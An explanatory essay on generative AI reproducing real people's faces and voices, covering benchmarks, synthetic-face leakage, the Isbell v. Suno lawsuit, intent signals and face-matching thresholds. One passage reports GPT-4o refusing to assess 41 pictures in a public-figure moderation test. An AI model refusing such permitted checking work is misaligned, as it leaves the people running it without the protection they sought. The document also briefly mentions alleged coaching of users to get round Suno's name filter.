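Naming a celebrity made a refusal much more likely, at least from the strictest services. Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every request that named a person or character, and the requests they accepted were mainly for logos. For Daniel Craig, the researchers showed one result from each of the 14 models for four kinds of request, two with his name and two without. The judge found something recognisable in 19 of the 56 results, and seven were refusals.

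Google's Nano Banana refused 39 per cent of the short descriptions of celebrities but only 4 per cent of the keyword lists. The wording of the request probably mattered, since we would expect a smaller gap if the model were checking only finished faces. However, Nano Banana gave no specific error message for blocked content, and the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals.

The description-only requests also don't show how often an innocent user gets a celebrity by accident. The researchers use them to represent "inadvertent" generation, but the language model wrote each one from a particular celebrity's name. These requests are closer to that of the designer who describes an actor's features without naming the actor than to that of the user in case B, who wants any middle-aged detective. Ordinary requests presumably produce celebrities less than 7 or 8 per cent of the time.

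The judge was also unreliable. On a separate set of 14,809 images, it agreed with human labels 68 per cent of the time and reported famous subjects too often. I estimate from the published scores that about four in ten of its positive answers on that set were wrong according to the labels, although some of those images may have shown a famous subject other than the one in the label. False alarms seem less common for generated faces, since the judge flagged hardly any of PixArt-Sigma's.

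The judge also counted any recognisable subject, so a picture of an unknown man in a jacket with a famous logo would count as a success for a celebrity request. It can't recognise people it has never learnt about, so the benchmark would miss nearly every likeness of a private person. The researchers say their results do not assess legal risk, and that the legal test for similarity differs from theirs.

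### Telling memory from coincidence

Research on synthetic faces shows that it is hard to tell a memorised face from a chance likeness. Developers increasingly train face-recognition software on generated faces, partly to avoid using photographs of people who never consented. This protects those people only if the generator doesn't reproduce the faces it was trained on.

*Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared every generated face in six synthetic datasets with every photograph used to train the generator, and examined the 1,500 closest pairs for each dataset. Face-recognition software treated almost all of these pairs as the same person, at a setting that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 on a standard benchmark.

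People looking at the pairs were less convinced. The researchers set aside pairs that didn't look like the same person to human observers, along with pictures of children, whose faces are hard to tell apart, and pictures with no face. They published only examples on which several observers all agreed. They found such examples in all six datasets, so at least some of the copying is real, but a handful of examples can't show how common it is.

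*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a more favourable review of synthetic datasets, points out that collections of real photographs probably overlap. A generated face may therefore match a photograph in one collection because the generator was trained on photographs of the same person in another.

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared nine synthetic datasets with real photographs, including, as a control, collections that the generators had never used. The usual method matched nearly every synthetic face to somebody in two of the larger collections, even when the generator had not been trained on them. The researchers call this "phantom leakage". It happens because a collection of hundreds of thousands of photographs nearly always includes a stranger who looks similar. The results also varied widely between recognition programs. One matched 0.3 per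 cent of the faces in a dataset called HyperFace to a collection of celebrity photographs, and another matched 97.4 per cent.

The paper's own measure accounts for strangers who look alike. It matches each synthetic face with the most similar real face, and each real face with the most similar face belonging to someone else. The score is the percentage chance that a random synthetic face is closer to its match than a random real face is to its own. A score of 50 means that synthetic faces resemble real people about as much as real strangers resemble one another.

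When the researchers averaged the pictures of each synthetic person, three of the nine datasets scored above 50: IDNet (57), SFace2 (69) and CemiFace (93). CemiFace included copies of real photographs, five for every 55 pictures, but it still scored 89 without them. The researchers trace the problem mainly to its makers' use of real people's faces to specify whom the generator should draw.

Because the score is an average, a dataset can score below 50 and still contain copies. Another dataset, DCFace, scored no higher than 45, yet Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found convincing copies in it.

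Repeating the request with new starting noise is the easiest way to check whether a particular picture, such as the face on the café's poster, is a copy. If the same face returns in 30 of 50 pictures, the model has probably memorised it, whereas a chance likeness should usually disappear. The check can miss copies, because Yarkoni and colleagues found some that appeared only once. It can also flag faces that weren't memorised, because some models draw similar faces whatever the prompt.

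The rest of the picture can also help distinguish a memorised photograph from a chance likeness. A memorised photograph is often reproduced with its original pose and background, and a chance likeness would be unlikely to include the same kitchen tiles. The best evidence is the original photograph in the training data, but usually only the developer can look for it.

### What developers can foresee

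Developers have known about unrequested likenesses for years. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an analysis of more than 100,000 requests from early users before the model's release. About 3,500 of the images, less than 2.6 per cent, contained public figures, and the model occasionally drew one whom the user had not named. In response, OpenAI extended its list of blocked names and added an output classifier for public figures. It didn't say how many of the likenesses were unrequested, so 2.6 per cent is only an upper limit on their share of those users' images.

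A developer can find memorised faces by testing, but can at best estimate how often chance likenesses occur. Yarkoni and colleagues have published their list of phrases, so a company that still offers Stable Diffusion 1.4 can easily check which of them produce a real person's likeness. It seems fair to expect developers to search for memorised faces before release, but only to respond quickly to complaints about chance likenesses.

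Copies are easier to detect than to prevent. When Yarkoni and colleagues tried an existing detector on their templates, it caught 72 per cent of the copies, but about half of its alarms were false. A matching technique for preventing copies reduced the number of phrases that reproduced a template from 28 to 22, but sometimes stopped the model from drawing the product the user had asked for. Removing repeated photographs before training might work better if the software also looks for repeated parts of pictures.

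For downloadable models, that may be the developer's only good opportunity. A company that runs its own service can add a filter after somebody complains, but a developer can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or remove the faces stored in them.

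## What a request reveals about its purpose

A company that runs its own service can act on a request before a likeness is generated. At that point, it has the user's words, any attached files and whatever it has stored about the account. It has to look for target intent and harmful intent in these, without the emails and witnesses that courts rely on.

### Names

Typing a full name is the most obvious sign of target intent. The models in the Sony AI benchmark produced something recognisable nearly twice as often when the request included a name. But a name is very weak evidence of harmful intent. A teenager who wants a poster of a footballer and a fraudster who wants the same footballer to recommend a betting site could both type the footballer's name followed by "smiling, in a suit".

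A user who includes a person's name in a request doesn't always want a picture of that person. They might want a street scene on Martin Luther King Boulevard, a portrait lit like an Annie Leibovitz photograph, or a detective who looks nothing like Benedict Cumberbatch. A filter that only searches for names would flag all three requests. A language model that reads the whole sentence should do better, because the surrounding words usually show why the user included the name.

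Checking a name intrudes little on the user's privacy, because they have already typed it. Storing the names is more sensitive, since a list of everybody whose picture someone has asked for could reveal a crush or a grudge. A list of protected names would also affect privacy, because private people who wanted to be on it would have to give their details to every company that offers a generator.

When several people share a name, software tends to treat the name as a reference to the most famous of them. Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indianapolis, was practising long before Mark E. Zuckerberg founded Facebook. In September 2025 the lawyer sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, for negligence and breach of contract. Rogelberg (2025), in *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta*, describes the lawyer's allegation that Meta had disabled his accounts nine times in eight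 years for "impersonating a celebrity". He said that Meta sometimes took four to six months to restore an account, and that it kept the $11,000 he had spent on advertising. Meta reinstated his account, which it said it had disabled in error.

Treating an unfamiliar Mark Zuckerberg as an impostor may be right in most cases, but it is wrong every time for this man, who really has that name. An average error rate doesn't show that the same person is affected repeatedly. If Meta wrongly suspended one account in a hundred each year at random, almost nobody with two accounts would be suspended nine times in eight years. But a namesake's suspensions all have the same cause, so a namesake who has been suspended once is likely to be suspended again.

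The lawyer also alleged that Meta made him submit scans of his driving licence and credit card, and videos of his face, after every suspension. According to The Indiana Lawyer, he said the suspensions continued even though his account was marked as verified. A real impostor can abandon an account and open another, so identity checks like these may mostly collect private documents from honest people.

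### Isbell v. Suno

A name in a request can also stand for a sound. Suno sells an app that turns a written request into a song with a title, a description and a cover picture. On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against the company in federal court. They hope to represent musicians generally.

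The complaint contains 17 counts but no copyright claim, as Music Business Worldwide points out. The musicians rely on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois law about biometric data (bodily measurements that can identify someone). They want damages, Suno's profits from the alleged conduct, and an order against using musicians' names, voices and identifying attributes without consent. They say they don't claim to own any genre or style.

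The main evidence is what Suno produced from prompts that contained only a musician's name. "Ed Calle" produced two Latin jazz songs, both titled "Ed Calle", with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees. The picture would suit many saxophonists' albums, but the title identifies Calle to anyone who has heard of him, whatever the music sounds like. "The Chicks" produced country-pop with a fiddle and layered female harmonies, which fits the band. But the lyrics included "Chicks, chicks, you got me humming", so the model may have treated the name partly as an ordinary word.

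The musicians attribute the intent to Suno rather than its customers. They write that their claims center on "Suno's own conduct, not any act by a user", because before any user typed a name, Suno had already built a system that responds to names. They don't rely on any song copying a recording, and they say the system uses musicians' identities even when its songs are imperfect imitations. Their case therefore depends less on close resemblance than David Greene's does. FindLaw calls the theory ambitious because the court would have to accept that a model can use someone's identity commercially without a photograph, a direct voice clone or an exact recording.

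On 3 November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that Suno argued that a prompt is the user's act, that its training data has no field for artists' names, and that the law doesn't protect style. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that its lawyers compared a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Suno says it translates names into descriptive tags, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". It also argued that the First Amendment protects using names as shorthand, and that the musicians' claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime" overlapping with copyright.

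The comparison with a producer is good because musicians often describe a sound by naming someone who makes it. A user who wants a Duran Duran feel for a party invitation may not care about the singer's voice. But the same words would mean something else if the producer said them to an Isbell impersonator, and the lawsuit is partly about whether Suno's model is more like a versatile session band or an impersonator.

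Replacing the name with tags is a sensible response to this ambiguity, as long as only the tags reach the model. Users then get the genre but not the singer, whichever they wanted. The musicians doubt that it works this way. They say that after Suno rejected the name of the salsa singer Hector Lavoe, it still produced a song imitating his bright, slightly nasal voice. That could be a coincidence, since the tags for salsa might often produce such a voice. To test this fairly, someone could make 50 songs after typing his name and 50 from the same tags alone, then have his fans judge blind which ones sound like him. The musicians also allege that users could easily get round Suno's filter, and that marketers paid by Suno taught them how.

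Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) describes another argument from the plaintiffs, that Suno shows it has identified a musician when it removes the name and suggests "similar styles" instead. That can't be enough to make Suno liable, because no filter can block a name without recognising it, and every safeguard would then become evidence against the company that built it. But it makes it harder for Suno to say that it can't tell when a customer has asked for a particular musician.

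Suno argues that the prompt is the user's act and that the user only wanted a genre. Together, these arguments imply that nobody was aiming at Calle, which is odd because there are two songs called "Ed Calle".

On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint with 16 more plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno* (Costa, 2026) calls The Chicks the highest-profile act to join so far. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) explains that the additions respond to one of Suno's objections, that the original four plaintiffs could not sue in states where they didn't live or on behalf of dead artists.

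The new version also covers v6, which Suno released in September and says it built from scratch using only licensed music. The musicians reply that a record label can license a recording without having the right to license the performer's identity. They allege that v6 still accepts their names, and that it put Colón's, with the accent, into the lyrics of a salsa song.

Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion on 25 November "in light of the amended complaint". The order was procedural. The musicians had replaced the complaint that the motion attacked, so Suno can make its arguments again against the new one. Houghton writes that the order kept the case alive, but the judge did not decide whether Suno had used anyone's identity, whether a name is shorthand for a genre, or whose act it is to prompt the system.

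### Descriptions that fit one person

A description can be as precise as a name. "The current mayor of Lyon" fits only one person, and software with up-to-date facts can identify them. Descriptions of appearance, like the benchmark's description of Daniel Craig, are usually less conclusive. A novelist who asks for "a one-armed judge who breeds falcons" may describe a real judge without knowing she exists.

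Some descriptions only make sense to people who know the person. Suppose a user asks for "the red-haired chemistry teacher at St Anne's, the one with the limp", asleep at her desk with an empty bottle. The model probably can't identify her. The word "the" and the name of the school suggest that the user has somebody in mind, and the bottle suggests an unkind purpose, although a comic novel could contain the same scene. To find out whether the teacher exists, the company would have to search for her and collect information about a private person to protect her.

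Even a fairly accurate signal will mostly flag innocent requests if few users are looking for a real person. Suppose that in 1 per cent of requests, the user is looking for a particular real person but doesn't say so. A signal, such as an unusually detailed description, catches 80 per cent of these requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The table shows the results for 10,000 requests.

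| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly seek a real person | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged requests, 80, or about 14 per cent, are covert. If the company refused them all, it would turn away about six innocent users for every covert one. For half of the flagged requests to be covert, the signal would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.8 per cent of all innocent requests.

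If a second signal of the same quality made its mistakes independently of the first, requiring both would raise the share from 14 to about 72 per cent but catch only 64 of the 100 covert requests. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. A novelist who triggers one signal by describing a character's scar will probably trigger the other by mentioning the character's job and home town.

The signal is still useful, because a flagged request is 14 times as likely to be covert as an average one. That justifies a closer look at the finished picture, which delays an innocent user by a few seconds, but it doesn't justify suspending anyone's account.

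### Uploads and add-on models

Someone who uploads a photograph of a face has usually chosen a particular person, but the software can't determine whether that person is the user, their late grandmother or a stranger from a dating site. The instructions are better evidence of harm. "Remove the lamp post behind her" and "remove her clothes" could accompany the same photograph, and the company can refuse the second request without knowing anything more about the user.

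People also upload photographs for reasons unrelated to anyone's identity, such as copying a pose or the lighting. A photograph may happen to include a stranger in the background, or the face may come from another image generator and not belong to a real person.

Recordings raise similar problems. According to a note in the *Class Action Complaint*, Suno asks users who upload a voice to consent to the processing of data "that may be considered biometric information". A user who consents may still be uploading someone else's voice.

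A company could compare uploads with a gallery of well-known faces or voices, or with a live video of the user. Either check involves measuring someone's face or voice. In their Illinois claims, the musicians accuse Suno of computing "voiceprints" from features such as pitch and breathing without the singers' written consent. A gallery that protected singers from imitation would need similar measurements, so a company might have to ask singers for permission before including them.

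An add-on model is even stronger evidence of target intent than an upload. It is a small file of adjustments to a large image or voice model. People make one by training it on a collection of pictures or recordings, often of a single person, which is hard to do by accident. With the add-on running, a request for "a man reading a newspaper" can return the same real man every time, so you can't tell from the prompt whom the user wants.

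The intent to depict a particular person belongs to whoever trained the add-on. A user who downloads a file called "Nordic Woman 3" may have no idea that it draws a particular Danish teacher. The file is also weak evidence of harm, because an actor might train one on their own face and license it to studios. A company could ask to see the training pictures, but these might include hundreds of private photographs. It would be less intrusive to generate a few dozen faces with the add-on and check whether they all look like the same person. The company can't make either check if users run the add-on on their own computers.

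### Earlier requests, products and accounts

Two requests that look harmless separately can reveal a purpose when a company considers them together. In one demonstration for the Suno lawsuit, someone typed "The Chicks", saved the vocals from one of the resulting songs, and used them to sing Ford's jingle "Have you driven a Ford lately". The first step looks like the work of a fan, and the jingle alone doesn't point to any particular singer. Together they look much like what Ford's agency did to Bette Midler.

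This conclusion would be wrong, because the people behind the demonstration weren't selling cars. They wanted evidence for a court.

Edits can show whether a user is moving towards or away from a likeness. "Closer, but give him the actor's chin" is fairly clear evidence that the user wants the image to resemble a real person. The café chain's designer might write "she looks too much like that actress, change the nose". A crude filter might flag both requests. To tell them apart, a company has to read the earlier conversation, which may include things the user would rather keep private, such as an illness or a divorce.

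The product is a useful signal that doesn't intrude on users' privacy, because it is the same for everyone. Customers of an advertisement maker usually have commercial intent, and people who use a face-swapping app usually have someone in mind. The product also affects what share of flagged requests are covert. If 20 per cent of an app's requests covertly sought a real person, about 80 per cent of the requests flagged by the same signal would be covert, instead of 14 per cent. A general-purpose assistant provides no such signal, because people use it for purposes as different as homework and fraud.

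Account history may be a company's best evidence of harm. If a user asks for a degrading picture of a colleague, is refused, and then requests 50 pictures of a woman who fits her description, an innocent explanation is unlikely. But biographers and devoted fans also return to one person for months. Families share accounts, and an abuser can open a new one. Past penalties are particularly unreliable evidence, since the Indiana lawyer's suspensions would have looked like those of a repeat offender.

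This is also the most intrusive signal, because the company has to keep and analyse months of requests from all its users to find a few who mean harm.

### What users say about their purpose

Companies can ask users what they want the picture for, or whether the person in it has agreed. The answer is useful only if dishonest users would answer differently from honest ones. Suppose 95 per cent of users who have permission tick a box saying so, and 90 per cent of those without permission tick it too. If the company initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a user had permission, it should raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent when the user ticks the box.

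The box may still do some good by reminding honest users to ask for permission first. A false tick could also later help show in court that a user knew they needed it.

Users reveal much more when they admit to a bad purpose. Someone who writes "make it look like she really said it, so the parents complain" has disclosed both a target and a plan to deceive, and few people would write that without meaning it. Exceptions include a screenwriter drafting a scene or a teacher preparing a lesson about deepfakes. But if companies refuse everyone who admits to a bad purpose, users will learn not to admit it.

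Even an honest claim of permission can be wrong. In the dispute over v6, Suno has licences from music companies, but the musicians say only performers can license their identities. Similarly, a user might have a signed contract with a photographer but no permission from the person in the photograph. Checking with that person would be much more reliable, but it would mean collecting identity documents or recordings from somebody who may never have used the product.

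### Why harmful intent is harder to read

A user who wants the output to resemble a particular person usually has to give the model a name, a description, a photograph, a recording or an add-on, and the company can look for any of these as evidence of that intent. The main exception is a user who generates many faces from a vague prompt and keeps one that looks like the person.

A harmful plan doesn't have to show in the request, because the user can carry it out after receiving the picture. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a realistic picture of the same mayor shaking hands with a man in a dark suit. Most want it for satire or a school project, but 30 intend to present it as proof of a bribe. If all the requests are identical and come from new accounts, software has no basis for picking out the 30. A more capable model wouldn't help, because neither the requests nor the accounts contain the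 information needed to tell the users apart.

This also makes it difficult to measure how well software infers intent. Researchers can test guesses about target intent by asking users whom they had in mind, and most users have little reason to lie. But fraudsters won't label their own requests as fraudulent. Researchers can write malicious requests themselves, but real fraudsters try to write like everyone else, so detecting the researchers' requests shows only that a model's judgments match their idea of what malice looks like.

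Software can detect target intent with some reliability, at least when the user supplies a full name, a clear photograph or an add-on trained on one person. Shared names and descriptions are less reliable evidence. Judgments of harmful intent are mostly guesses, unless the user admits to a plan or asks for something that would be degrading whatever the reason. A company can refuse a degrading request because of what the picture would show, which is one argument for training models to judge their outputs instead of their users' motives.

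## Measuring resemblance in generated faces and voices

A company can use software to check whether a generated picture or recording resembles a real person, since it can't ask an audience about each one before showing it to the user. The software measures how alike two faces or voices are and treats any score above a certain level as a match.

### How software compares two faces or voices

The usual steps appear in a set of slides by Patrick Grother of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests face recognition programs from around the world. As Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes it, a comparison works like this:

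1. The program finds the face in a picture and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions.
2. A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding.
3. The program does the same with a reference photograph.
4. It compares the two embeddings and calculates a similarity score.
5. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

Developers train the network on photographs of many people, with many photographs of each person. They adjust it until photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers in an embedding don't usually correspond to anything we could name, such as the length of a nose.

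Voice software works similarly. It typically cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. A network then combines the slices into one embedding for the whole recording. Developers train the network to recognise a speaker regardless of the words spoken, so the embedding may capture the sound of a voice better than its timing. That could matter to someone like David Greene, who recognised himself partly by his cadence and filler words.

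Many programs use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as the similarity score. For embeddings *a* and *b*, with *n* numbers each, the formula is:

cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but these examples use two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the score is 0. In the NAMESAKES study, Alper and colleagues first scaled every embedding to length 1, which makes the division unnecessary.

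A similarity score means little unless you know which program produced it. Grother gives the results from four programs that compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The third column shows how often pictures of different people score at least as high with the same program.

| Program | Score | False match rate at that score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
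| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | About 1 in 2 | Failed match |

A similarity score of 0.41 is strong evidence of a match on one program, while 0.56 isn't enough on another. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match. This also applies to the scores in Greene's complaint.

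### Choosing a threshold

A false match is a pair of pictures of different people that reaches the threshold, and a miss is a pair of the same person that falls below it. The table gives invented results for 10,000 same-person pairs and 10 million different-person pairs.

| Threshold | Misses | False matches | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
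| 0.5 | 600 | 10 | 1 in 1 million |

Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. No setting eliminates both, because pictures of two strangers can look more alike than two pictures of the same person.

The system's owner chooses the threshold. NIST explains that owners usually start from the false alarm rate they can accept, which may depend on how many cases their human reviewers can handle. At a company that runs an image generator, the size of the review team could therefore help determine who counts as recognisable.

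The actor on the café poster would want a lower threshold for resemblance than the café chain would. The law offers little help in setting it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) points out that, for laws on sexual imagery, official guidance doesn't specify how closely an output must resemble someone to identify them.

### How accurate the software is on photographs

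Face recognition is now very accurate on good photographs. In early 2026, a program from Iris ID ranked 112th out of more than 350 in a NIST test that used photographs taken at border crossings. It missed only 1.08 per cent of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Searching a gallery is harder than comparing two pictures, because the program has to give a low score to everybody in the gallery except the right person. The best programs still make few errors. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15 per cent of the people in the gallery, at a setting that raised a false alarm in one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in it.

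Grother also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched the gallery with ten programs. They ranked the portrait first even when the search picture showed him in shadow or in full profile.

Face recognition software makes more errors when a face has aged. One 2024 program, searching with photographs taken ten years later, failed to find 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose gallery photographs showed them as young teenagers. Software may similarly miss a generated likeness of a former child star that fans would recognise, if the image model was trained on old films but the gallery photograph is recent.

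False matches are also more common in some groups than others. Grother shows one program's results for men aged 20 to 35, all at the same threshold. The program falsely matched two men born in Poland in about one comparison in 24,000, and two men born in Ghana in about one in 1,550.

The make-up of a gallery also affects false alarms, since a face has more chances to match when the gallery contains many similar people. In NIST's searches with one program, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery contained only 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so their greater number can explain only a small part of the gap. False alarms were about 19 times as common for West African women as for Eastern European women, even though the gallery contained fewer West African women.

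A company could set a different threshold for each group, but its software would first have to guess the ethnicity of every face. NIST notes that systems normally use one threshold because they can't adjust it to the person in the picture.

### Why generated faces are different

Grother lists the conditions under which a face recognition search should succeed. One is that nobody has manipulated the image, and a generated face arguably fails that condition. He also warns against giving neural networks unusual inputs. For example, shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high score against the wrong person. Most generated faces are sharp, so this particular problem may be rare, but it shows that an unfamiliar kind of picture can produce a false match as well as make a true match harder to find.

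The usual error rates require a correct answer for each comparison. Two passport photographs either show the same person or don't, and NIST can check the records. A face that a model invented isn't a photograph of anybody, so if it scores 0.5 against an actor, we can't look up whether that is a false match. The answer depends on whether the audience would recognise the actor, which NIST's tests don't measure.

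Generated faces are also not a random sample of strangers. Alper and colleagues found that the faces a model draws for unfamiliar names with similar associations can be nearly identical on average. If a model's typical middle-aged man scores above the threshold against one actor, a filter would flag thousands of innocent pictures for that resemblance, even if its false match rate on passport photographs was very low. If the typical face resembles nobody in the gallery, the filter could raise fewer false alarms than expected from that rate.

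A model can also mix two people's features. Grother describes how criminals use software to blend two faces into one passport photograph that resembles each person closely enough for both to travel on it. An image generator could produce a similar blend by accident, and face recognition software might match it to two actors even though viewers would name neither.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran different programs on the same synthetic faces and found that the choice of program also matters a great deal. A company therefore needs to test its filter on its own generator. It could generate 100,000 faces from ordinary requests, compare them with its gallery, and show a sample from both sides of the threshold to people familiar with the celebrities.

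### What happens at scale

Even a tiny error rate causes many false alarms when a system compares millions of pictures with thousands of people. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million, the gallery contains 10,000 people, and every comparison is independent of the others. The chance that an invented face matches at least one person in the gallery is:

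1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

The system would therefore flag about 1 per cent of pictures of invented people. If users generated 100 million such pictures, it would flag about a million.

| People in the gallery | Average matches per invented face | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | About 63% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | Practically certain |

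Some faces look like many other people's, so real comparisons are not independent. This doesn't change the average number of matches, but it concentrates them on fewer pictures, so the system might flag somewhat less than 1 per cent of pictures.

Most of the flags could still be wrong. Suppose that, besides those 100 million pictures, users generate 100,000 that do show someone in the gallery, and the system catches 90 per cent of them. It would flag 90,000 true likenesses and about a million false ones, so about 8 per cent of the flagged pictures would show someone in the gallery.

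If the gallery held everyone alive, keeping false alarms at 1 per cent would require a false match rate of about one in 800 billion. Better software is unlikely to reach that rate, because some real people look almost the same. Grother shows that software usually matches identical twins with each other, and by his figures about 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins. Many of the 8,000 people who matched an invented face might agree that it resembled them.

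Leaving out the threshold would produce more false matches. Some police systems always return a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as the top eight, for an investigator to examine. Grother points out that such a search has a false alarm rate of 100 per cent when the person isn't in the gallery. An invented person is never in the gallery, so an image generator that used this method would return eight wrong names for every invented face.

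An automated resemblance test therefore needs a limited gallery, and somebody has to decide whom to include. The company can easily find photographs of film stars, but it has none of the schoolgirl whose classmates want to humiliate her, and the test can't protect her unless she or her parents provide one.

The chance of a false match also depends on which groups are in the gallery. If a gallery contained 1,000 young men of the same age and background as an invented face, Grother's rates imply that the face would match at least one of them about 4 per cent of the time for Polish men and about 48 per cent of the time for Ghanaian men. If matches were blocked, users who asked for pictures of young Ghanaian men would have about half of their requests wrongly refused.

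### Galleries of celebrities

Companies can limit the gallery to famous people, who are the most likely to appear in generated images because image models are trained on many pictures of them. *REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used the Giphy Celebrity Detector, which compares a face with a fixed set of celebrities. The detector's average scores on the paper's generated pictures were 0.87 for Brad Pitt, 0.90 for Joe Biden and 1.00 for Elon Musk.

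The researchers were testing a system that finds the celebrity in a picture and replaces the face with that of "a random person", instead of blocking the picture. This is much better for a user who only wanted a man in a suit. After editing, the detector's score for the original celebrity fell to 0.00 in all these cases.

Replacing the face doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new face is also generated and could resemble someone else. The detector gave the edited faces scores of 0.11 to 0.26 for other celebrities. These are weak matches and probably mean little, but the detector can only match faces to people on its list, so it would miss even an exact resemblance to anyone else.

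### Judges that look at the whole picture

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so a company can show it the finished picture and ask whether the picture contains a public figure. The model relies on what it learnt about famous people in training, so it doesn't need a gallery of reference photos. The company can change the rule by rewriting the question. The model can also use clues that face recognition software leaves out, such as a helmet, a catchphrase on a sign or a name badge.

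Singh and colleagues gave three of these models the same instructions and a set of 800 generated pictures showing various kinds of restricted content, including five public figures. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 82.9 per cent of the pictures made to show public figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 61.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model that anyone can download, flagged 60.4 per cent.

The two lower scores had different causes. Qwen often failed to recognise the less prominent people. GPT-4o refused to assess 41 pictures, 40 of which contained public figures, and the researchers counted each refusal as a miss. It flagged 78.2 per cent of the pictures it did assess. Refusing to discuss famous faces may protect privacy in a chat, but it hinders a company that wants to protect those same people from imitation. The company can see a refusal and send the picture to another model, but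 it can't see when Qwen has missed somebody.

These percentages show only how many of the intended likenesses the models detected. The researchers did not measure false alarms, so a model that reported a public figure in almost every picture would have scored very well. A model also got credit for reporting any public figure, even if it mistook the subject for a different one. Some of the pictures may not have looked like the person in the prompt, in which case it was correct not to report a public figure. The Sony AI benchmark did measure false alarms, and its judge reported famous subjects too often.

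Gemini was also slower than Qwen. It typically took 7.2 seconds per picture, mostly because of the connection to Google's servers, while Qwen took 1.6 seconds on the researchers' own hardware. A seven-second wait may be acceptable when making a poster but not during a live conversation.

### Letting people enrol

An enrolment system compares outputs with the faces or voices of people who have asked for protection. Unlike a celebrity gallery, it can include a teacher or a schoolgirl. But to be protected, the schoolgirl would have to enrol before anyone made a fake of her, and with every company whose generator her classmates might use. Each company would then hold a record of her face, and she can't change her face if somebody steals the record.

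Enrolment becomes harder to run as more people sign up, because false matches increase. With 10 million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a million, an invented face would match ten of them on average, so blocking every match would make the generator almost useless.

False matches are more manageable for each enrolled person. If users generate 100 million invented faces, each enrolled person should get about 100 false matches, however many others have signed up, and could look through them in a few minutes. So instead of blocking matches automatically, a company could send them to the person concerned, who could decide whether to complain.

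This approach is reasonable for a video platform, where the videos are already public. It is much less suitable for a private image generator. To ask a stranger whether a picture looks like them, the company would have to show them something another user made in private, such as a birthday card or an illustration of a traumatic memory. It would do this about 100 times for every true or imagined victim, and nearly all the pictures would be unrelated to the person who received them.

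Some people will also enrol with photographs of someone else, such as a rival, and could then see, and perhaps remove, everything that resembles that person. The company can prevent this by checking identity documents or asking for a live video, but both require collecting more private information.

### Lists of permitted voices

A voice assistant usually has to speak in only a few voices, so the company can compare the voice in each reply with the one the assistant is supposed to use, and stop the reply if they don't match. The company doesn't need to know whose voice the assistant used by mistake.

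Some assistants generate speech directly from the sound of the conversation so far, which includes the user's own voice, so the model could imitate that voice even if nobody asked it to. Comparing the output with a gallery of celebrity voices would not catch the imitation of an ordinary user. Checking the output against a list of permitted voices would protect that user without any earlier recording of them.

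Checking against a permitted voice also takes only one comparison per reply instead of thousands, however many people are protected. A false match against a gallery blocks an innocent output, but a false match against the permitted voice lets an imitation through. If the software fails to recognise the permitted voice, perhaps because the assistant laughed or whispered, it cuts off a good reply.

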